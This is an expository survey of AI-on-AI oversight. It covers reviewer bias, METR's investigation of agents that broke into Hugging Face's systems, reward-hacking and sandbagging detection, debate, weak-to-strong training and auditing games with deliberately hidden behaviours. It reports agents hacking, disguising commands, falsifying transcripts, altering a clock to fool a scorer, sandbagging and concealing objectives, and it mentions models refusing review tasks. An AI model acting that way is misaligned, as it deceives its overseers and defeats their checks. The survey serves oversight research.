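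Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, calculated from the probability each model gives to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of four-option questions would agree about 81% of the time. If two such models agree 95% of the time, their similarity is about 0.73. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

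Most of this evidence is about answering questions, and it may overstate the problem for review. Saunders and colleagues expected recognising errors to be easier than avoiding them. If so, a model can recognise an error it would have made itself. This is less reassuring for questions of fact, where Song and colleagues found that rechecking hardly helped.

A reviewer may also favour its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. They also identified their own summaries more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries increased or decreased accordingly,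 which suggests that recognition is at least part of the cause.

When a model prefers its own summaries, it is hard to tell whether it is biased or its summaries are better. A newer test, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), therefore used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where the right answer is known. Much of the preference was justified, since the models that favoured their own answers were often right. It was harmful when a model's own answer was wrong. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but favoured them more. Letting models reason at length before judging reduced this bias.

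That is a problem when copies of the writer act as reviewers, because a reviewer is useful only when the writer is wrong. Even if the bias is small on average across all answers, it can do most of its damage in those cases.

### An investigation of agents by agents

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, shows what happens when people must rely on a model to review others at this scale. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

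The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They didn't have time to read all this, so they gave most of the reading to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often directed further instances of their own. The work used roughly \$400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could easily check.

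GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of it, and nearly all the rest were instances of an unreleased research model.

Some of the reviewers' mistakes were ordinary. One instance left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Better prompts reduced the errors somewhat, but METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

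GPT-5.6 Sol also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless-sounding description, with approval from other agents in the group. The instance that summarised the episode did not make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked another instance to review the case, it replied that the first summary might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because the agent had approval for the change.

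METR saw no evidence that either instance had understated the deception on purpose. But the investigators say they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in some of its analysis, and they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Other instances of the model had cooperated extensively with agents in activity that the model recognised as unwanted, and reading about this might have made the reviewers more likely to join in. It's impossible to tell from the misleading summary alone whether the reviewer was careless, sympathetic or dishonest.

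The investigators could check some conclusions without relying on the reviewers' judgement. For example, they checked how much of the activity their transcripts covered by taking 100 random messages and looking for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. There is no comparable way to check whether an agent meant to deceive.

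The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. Many of the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they looked for ways to falsify the record. At least 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as different ones. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. Still, a reviewer that sees only a transcript can be no more reliable than that transcript, and agents that expect a review have a reason to tamper with the record.

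METR says the investigation would not have been feasible in the time available without AI. A model from another developer would at least not have been reviewing copies of itself. But it could still have been careless, and the correlations Kim and colleagues found suggest it would have made some of the same mistakes as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Finding rare misconduct

This investigation had no answer key, so nobody could calculate an error rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2025) had already built an answer key for simpler cases. Its MALT dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, 2,690 of which people have reviewed. It includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking, broadly defined as ignoring or getting round the rules of a task.

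Natural examples of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) were much harder to find, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage tasks or hold back, then had another model remove mentions of this instruction from its reasoning. In the edited transcripts, Claude seemed to have decided to sandbag by itself, though it was often more open about it than a model trying to hide it would be.

A reviewer model reads each transcript in pieces and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. Lowering the score that triggers an alarm catches more misconduct but also flags more innocent transcripts. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of innocent transcripts during an evaluation. At that false-alarm rate, the best reviewers caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

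In one of the surprising misses, an agent that had to make a program run faster instead altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the real time. The reviewer, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0 and reported only legitimate improvements, even though the alteration was visible in the code, with a comment explaining it.

METR tested reviewers with the agent's written reasoning hidden. They detected reward hacking about as well without it, because this kind of cheating usually leaves traces in the code, but they were worse at detecting sandbagging. An agent that deliberately gives a wrong answer may produce the same output as one that can't give the right answer, so the difference may appear only in its reasoning, if at all.

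Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with newer reviewers, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest reviewers caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Models a year newer seem better at catching reward hacking but hardly better at catching sandbagging, though this was a pilot and the dataset has few natural examples. Two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts when given METR's original prompt.

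How useful an 80% catch rate is depends on how common the misconduct is. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 contain sandbagging. A reviewer that catches 80% of the bad transcripts flags 800 of them and misses 200. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000, which adds 49,950 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 63 is real. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, checking them all takes more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

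The company could have another model review the same transcripts and act only when both raise an alarm. The earlier formula for joint misses works for joint alarms too, with the rate of alarms in place of the rate of misses:

| Who has to raise the alarm | Bad transcripts flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 640 | about 2,500 | 20% |
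| Two reviewers, errors correlated at 0.5 | 720 | about 26,200 | 2.7% |

If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer removes 95% of the false alarms, but it also removes 160 real cases. If their errors are correlated at 0.5, it removes less than half of the false alarms, because it often flags the same innocent transcripts as the first reviewer.

A single reviewer that still caught 800 would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08% for half of its alarms to be real. That is about 60 times lower than the rate in these tests. It would also be hard to confirm with MALT, because a reviewer with that rate would be expected to flag fewer than one of the 1,014 transcripts that people have confirmed to be innocent.

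Hall and Thompson accept that the models they tested are not suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. But they think that such models are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is, since an estimate doesn't require anyone to find each case. If a reviewer catches a share $C$ of bad transcripts, raises false alarms on a share $F$ of innocent ones and flags a share $q$ of all transcripts, the share of bad ones is

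$$\pi = \frac{q - F}{C - F}.$$

In the example, the reviewer flags 50,750 transcripts, so $q = 5.075\%$. The formula gives $0.075/75 = 0.1\%$, which is exactly right.

However, this calculation is very sensitive to $F$ when misconduct is rare. If the real false-alarm rate is 5.1% and the company assumes 5%, the estimate comes out at 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. If the real false-alarm rate is 4.9%, the estimate is below zero. A test on 1,014 innocent transcripts measures $F$ only to within about 0.7 percentage points, which is far too imprecise. If a tenth of all transcripts contained misconduct, an error of 0.1 points in $F$ would hardly matter.

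For rare misconduct, the company can get a better estimate by having people read a random sample of the flagged transcripts. In a sample of 2,000, they would find about 32 real cases, which implies about 800 among all 50,750. Since the reviewer catches 80% of real cases, the total would be about 1,000, give or take 180. If people instead read 2,000 transcripts chosen at random from the whole million, they would expect to find only two real cases, and their estimate would be much less precise.

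This method doesn't depend on the false-alarm rate, but it still needs the right value for $C$. Most of the sandbagging in MALT comes from a model acting on instructions, and METR warns that real sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model. If the reviewer catches only 40% of real sandbagging, an estimate that assumes 80% will be half the true number. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether a model audits its own company's models fairly. If it doesn't, $C$ could also be lower for those models than for others, which would make comparisons between companies misleading.

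People can also use a model's scores to decide which transcripts to read first. Anthropic tested its pre-release auditing procedure on three saboteur models. The automated auditor exposed only one on its own. A human auditor then read some of the transcripts that the automated auditor had scored highest for concerning behaviour, and found the evidence needed to catch the other two.

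## A weaker overseer and a stronger system

Correction gets harder when the corrector is less capable than the system it corrects. People who oversee new models are increasingly in this position, and so are the older, more trusted models they use as overseers. Researchers call methods that help a supervisor oversee work it couldn't judge unaided *scalable oversight*. Most of these methods give the weaker party a smaller job than judging the whole task, such as settling one disputed detail or suggesting what the stronger model should look at again.

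Interactive proofs already let a weak verifier question a powerful prover, but someone has to design the questions for each kind of claim. In a debate, a second powerful model asks the questions.

### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models against each other. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so if true statements tend to win, the models learn to make them. After training, a model can answer questions without a debate.

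*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, which calls a software library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up a version number, without understanding the rest of the change.

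The debate stays short because each reply attacks a single point. Its success depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat this as an empirical question, but also prove how much a weak judge could gain in an ideal case.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are only six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count primes over a long range. Alice has to divide her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where her count is wrong:

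| Range | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice. She can't avoid this, because two true counts never add up to a false total. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a trillion numbers takes about 40 rounds.

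Under the general theorem, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle questions whose answers have short proofs if it sees one side's answer. If two perfect debaters argue in front of it, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation would take. (Complexity theorists call these two classes of questions NP and PSPACE.) The judge needs to know only enough about the task to check the last step, and doesn't need to know how the debaters work.

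However, the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets the last step wrong. Irving and colleagues worried that people might reject a true statement because it conflicts with what they already believe.

The judge in their own experiment was a small neural network that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, so no people or language were involved. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. Then an honest player and a liar, each arguing for a different digit, took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the researchers counted an image as a loss if any of the nine possible lies worked. If the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the figure fell to 74.4%.

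### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he knew which half of the range Alice had miscounted. A dishonest debater can do better than Alice by making an argument whose flaw nobody can locate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem and trace it to work by Barnes in 2020, where such arguments arose without anyone planning them.

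For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that one of these ten claims is false, but Bob has to say which, and he can only guess. Even if he guesses right, Alice divides that range into ten again, so he has to guess again.

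*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a far more powerful dishonest opponent. The debaters, however, must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, so they lose the advantage of examining only one branch.

Prover-estimator debate keeps that advantage by changing Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw, and instead gives the probability that each of Alice's claims is true. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller claims until a person can judge the last one. Alice's reward for that last claim is

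$$\text{reward} = d\,(t - \hat{p}),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is Bob's probability, $t$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and $d$ is $+1$ if Alice said "too low" and $-1$ if she said "too high". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Earlier rounds use a similar rule, with Bob's next set of probabilities in place of the person's judgement.

In the factoring example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice's overall claim is then certainly false, even though Bob doesn't know where the flaw is. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, which averages zero. She could gain on average only by knowing which claims are true, so an argument whose flaw neither side can find no longer benefits her.

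If Alice can find some of the flaws, Bob has to avoid the ones she can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can always produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, using about as much computation as she does. The computation he needs rises exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so Alice is allowed only a few at a time.

An honest Alice must be able to answer every smaller question her argument leads to, and the argument must be *stable* as well as correct. In a stable argument, if each supporting claim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion fails with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, for some small number $\rho$. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. Then $\rho$ is 4, so a 1% doubt about each study leaves at most a 4% doubt about the conclusion. For an argument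 of 100 steps that must all hold, $\rho$ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step may leave no confidence in the conclusion.

Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because they can't be distinguished from obfuscated ones. This errs on the side of safety, but it may exclude many correct arguments. A long proof looks unstable, as does a program that one faulty line could ruin, unless the honest side finds a more stable way to argue for it. For programs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a large set of tests, so that the argument depends little on any single test.

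The guaranteed reward for honesty is also small, which could make it hard for a training algorithm to detect. It is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for an argument with $d$ levels, or 1/4,096 when $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$. The theory is still being worked out, too. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrects this.

### Debates with real judges

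Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about a text that the judge couldn't read. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. Language models acting as judges were right 48% of the time without a debate, and they also did better with one.

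This is a large gain, but the debaters helped the judge partly by revealing passages from the hidden text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the text too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on mathematics, programming and logic, where nothing was hidden. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, and its gains over *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, were smaller than in the hidden-text experiments.

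Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. One model solved a problem and defended its solution, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge, who could see everything, then decided whether the solution was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles. The gain in the table is over consultancy, in points on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

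| Debater and judge | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (programs) | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (programs) | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (programs) | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

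The last two gains are too small to distinguish from zero. In both pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solution much less often with a critic involved, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence instead of a claim to test. Where debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for it.

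Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that even a weak judge must be able and willing to check what a critic tells it, though they say five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The judge got nearly all the benefit from a single criticism, so debate in these experiments worked much like ordinary review.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test in which the judges were 507 people, spread over five experiments, and several language models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known developments in science and technology, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to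 start with a false belief about the general topic.

The debates raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, where chance is 50%, whereas consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Groups using weighted votes did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carries over to related questions the debate didn't cover, but the increase on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is weak support because it was not statistically significant.

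*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with people that supports the same conclusion. Judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy.

Language-model judges gained less than human judges from Carro and colleagues' debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The models started with far more right answers than the people did, so they had fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose, as strong models do when they review their own work. Discussion among similar judges was also risky, because judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority adopted it. In more diverse groups, mistaken minorities adopted the right answer more often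 than correct minorities gave it up.

Very weak judges may do better if the models cooperate than if they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models resolve their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges but did slightly worse than debate with stronger ones.

All these experiments used debate to inform a judge, but the original proposal was to use it to train models. Carro and colleagues describe two recent attempts. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, by Kenton and colleagues, debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training with an AI's feedback. It is still an open question whether lying stays harder than refuting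 lies once models have trained against a particular judge.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tried something simpler. They fine-tuned a strong model on the answers of a weak one, mistakes included. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a future system that is more capable than they are. If the student only imitated its teacher, it would end up no better. To measure how far it does better, they calculate the *performance gap recovered*:

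$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

The strong ceiling is the score the same strong model gets after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 81%, the PGR is 21/30, or 70%. A student that copies all its teacher's mistakes has a PGR of zero.

A strong student model can outdo a weaker teacher because it may already have learned most of what the task requires, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which task it is. Scattered mistakes in those labels give the student no pattern to learn, but a capable student can learn systematic mistakes along with the task.

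Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 and brought it close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. But Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the effect did not appear on all tasks. The effect became stronger when training also encouraged the student to favour its own predictions. This helps if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its teacher, but it would preserve any bad tendencies in the student equally well.

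So a teacher can improve a system it doesn't understand, even when its own knowledge of the task is unreliable. The student is less certain to behave well where the teacher has no task knowledge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yang and others in which strong models did what a weak supervisor wanted on questions the supervisor knew about, but remained misaligned on the rest. The PGR can't reveal this where it matters most, because calculating the PGR requires a strong model trained on correct answers, and developers who had those answers wouldn't need a weak teacher. The measure is still a good target for research, and automated researchers now work on raising it.

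### Criticism from a weaker model

Jin and colleagues have the weak model criticise the strong model's answers, which is easier than supplying its own. The weak model might point out a gap in the reasoning or a missing condition, even if it couldn't solve the problem itself. The strong model then revises its answer.

This helped somewhat without any training. The strong model's accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond's science questions, and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, which tests whether answers follow precise instructions. In a separate test of 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that solved only 40% of them helped a model improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

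It isn't clear how much of this comes from what the critic said. Jin and colleagues compared revised answers with unrevised ones, but did not test revision without a critic. They did try reusing a single critique that had made a right answer wrong, where they could find one, and applying it to all the answers. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was right:

| | No critique | Weak critic | Harmful critique reused |
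|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |

On the science questions, a bad critique removed the whole benefit, so the critique's content mattered. On IFEval, even a bad critique produced most of the gain, which suggests the strong model mainly needed a second attempt.

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to give, without seeing a critique, the answers it would give after seeing a good one. On IFEval, its average score rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On a set of 121 science questions, its score rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

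This is system correction with help from a weaker model, but the weak model wasn't the only supervisor. The training used a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, and checking the answer requires an answer key or another reliable test. The critic needs less task knowledge than a teacher or judge only because that key or test is there to check the answers.

### How wide a gap an overseer can manage

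Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They had models play four games in which one acts as the overseer and another tries to defeat it, and rated both sides as in chess. If the overseer has rating $E_O$ and the system has rating $E_S$, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_S - E_O)/400}}.$$

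An overseer wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. These ratings measure skill in one game. Engels and colleagues also took a general rating for each model from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and fitted a line relating the two ratings. In debate, stronger judges did better, but stronger debaters were no harder to judge.

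When a system is 400 general points above its overseer, oversight succeeds an estimated 51.7% of the time in debate, only slightly more than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. The estimates for the other three games range from 9.4% to 13.5%.

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over a system of equal general ability, that the target is 800 general points above the first overseer, and that a general point is worth a point in the game for both sides. The formula then gives:

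| Steps in the chain | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are much better than one, but adding more eventually lowers the chance of success. A chain can also do worse than a single step. If the system has a 200-point advantage at equal ability and the target is 400 points above the overseer, one step succeeds 3% of the time and two steps succeed less than 1% of the time. Engels and colleagues found that, in general, chains help when the task favours the overseer, and a single step is best when it favours the system.

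The calculation depends only on how often an overseer wins, not on what it understands. But it treats the steps as independent and assumes that a system that passes one step is fit to oversee the next. A flaw missed at an early step could spoil every later one. The models also acted as adversaries only because they were prompted to, so the percentages are rough estimates of how such games go, not of how often real oversight would fail.

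### How much human marking a judge can save

People can also estimate a strong model's accuracy by marking a sample of its answers, and use a weaker judge to reduce the number they have to mark. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, no method of combining those verdicts with human marks can reduce that number by more than about half.

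Suppose the model is right 90% of the time, and so is the judge when it marks the model's answers. The most useful such judge never approves a wrong answer. It approves 80% of answers and rejects the other 20%, half of which are right. Human marks then only have to resolve the uncertainty about rejected answers. The variance of a mark, which determines how many marks people need, falls from $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ to $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$. About 556 human marks give the same precision as 1,000 without the judge.

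In general, if the model is right with probability $p$, people still need at least a share

$$\frac{1}{2p}$$

of the original marks. This is 83% for a model that is right 60% of the time, and it approaches one half as the model approaches perfection. Most judges would save less, because their mistakes are less conveniently arranged. A judge that approved everything would be right exactly as often as the model and save nothing.

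The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the judge's verdicts cost nothing, and that people mark a random sample of answers. It doesn't apply where checking is so much easier than answering that a weak model's verdicts are more accurate than a strong model's answers. It also doesn't limit how useful a judge can be for finding particular errors.

People could mark even fewer answers by checking only those the judge rejects, much as they might read only the transcripts a reviewer flags. In the example, about 110 marks would be enough. But they would then be assuming that the judge never approves a wrong answer, which they can't test by marking only rejected ones.

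## Finding the cause inside a model

An overseer with *black-box* access can only choose a model's inputs and read its outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. If correction requires causal knowledge, overseers with white-box access should be clearly better at diagnosis. Researchers have tested this by hiding a known fault in a model and measuring how often people or AI agents find it with different tools.

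### Reading a model's activity and changing it

For each word or piece of a word that it reads, a language model computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. It updates this list layer by layer, and the final version determines its prediction of the next word. Mathematically, the list is a vector $h$ in a space with thousands of dimensions. Interpretability researchers, who study how models work internally, look for *features*, which are directions $v$ in this space that stand for concepts. The strength of a feature at a given word is

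$$a = h \cdot v,$$

which is large when $h$ points in much the same direction as $v$. A feature that is strong on "Tokyo", "Paris" and "NYC" and weak elsewhere probably stands for cities.

A common tool for finding features is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. For each layer of the open model Llama-3.1-8B, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary of about 131,000 directions, which is 32 times the number of values in an activation. The directions come without names, so people or other models label each one by looking at the text where it is strongly active.

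A label shows what a feature tends to accompany, but the model might not use the feature for anything. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's activations and watch the output. In *activation patching*, they run a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace one activation with the matching one from "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changes from France to Italy, that activation carried information the answer depended on. In *steering*, they add a chosen direction to the activations and see how the model's behaviour changes.

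### The auditing game

People who audit a model for hidden problems usually can't tell what they have missed. In 2025, Marks and colleagues proposed measuring this with an *auditing game*, in which one team trains a model to have a known problem and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Their model had learned in training to conceal its objective, a form of reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, some models were sandbagging, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

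Human auditors can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that played the Marks game many times. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one case, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model.

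A single run of the agent won the game 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the figure to 42%. That is a large improvement, but four fully independent runs would already include at least one winner 43% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 0.43.$$

Pooling many runs should do better than this unless they often make the same mistake, or the pooling step sometimes discards the right answer.

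Anthropic found that interpretability tools and searching the training data were both key to winning the game. An auditor can learn the cause of a behaviour from a training document that explains it, without looking at the model's activations. So the agent's success does not show that an auditor has to look inside the model. Anthropic also warns that it developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates may not be representative.

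### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A result from one game might depend on how its model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is the coding model's habit of storing the expected test answers. Some models subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but treat everyone else normally.

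For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained two models on conversations that demonstrated it and two on invented documents that described it. Many of these models confessed when asked, on about 9% of test prompts if trained on conversations and 51% if trained on documents. A second round of training taught them not to confess. One version only showed the models examples of replies without confessions. Another also penalised confessions, and reduced the rates to about 1% and 2% respectively.

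The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end it could make up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The agent attempted each target 16 times with each set-up.

Three of the black-box tools let the auditor use the target in unusual ways. *Prefilling* makes the target start its reply with chosen words, *user sampling* has it write the user's next message, and *text completion* has it continue raw text outside any conversation. In the assisted version of each tool, a second model wrote varied prompts and ran the target on all of them.

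| Auditor's tools | Hidden behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of the three tools, unassisted | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The other white-box tools did better than steering towards honesty, but none matched the assisted black-box tools. How much they helped depended on the target's training. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models trained on conversations, the tools made little difference. After the tougher training, the auditor did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with a white-box tool than without one.

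Sometimes white-box tools made a large difference. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts on one such model. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in 8 attempts. But it succeeded in 15 with assisted prefilling, and in 15 with assisted text completion.

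No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. The auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts with assisted user sampling, a black-box tool that has the model write a user's message. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. A black-box tool can therefore show an auditor something about how a behaviour arose, as well as how the model behaves.

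All 56 models had a hidden behavior, and the auditor faced no penalty for making ten guesses instead of one, so these success rates don't account for false accusations. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that did check for them by including two harmless models alongside three saboteurs. The auditors flagged neither harmless model, but two is a very small sample, and the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

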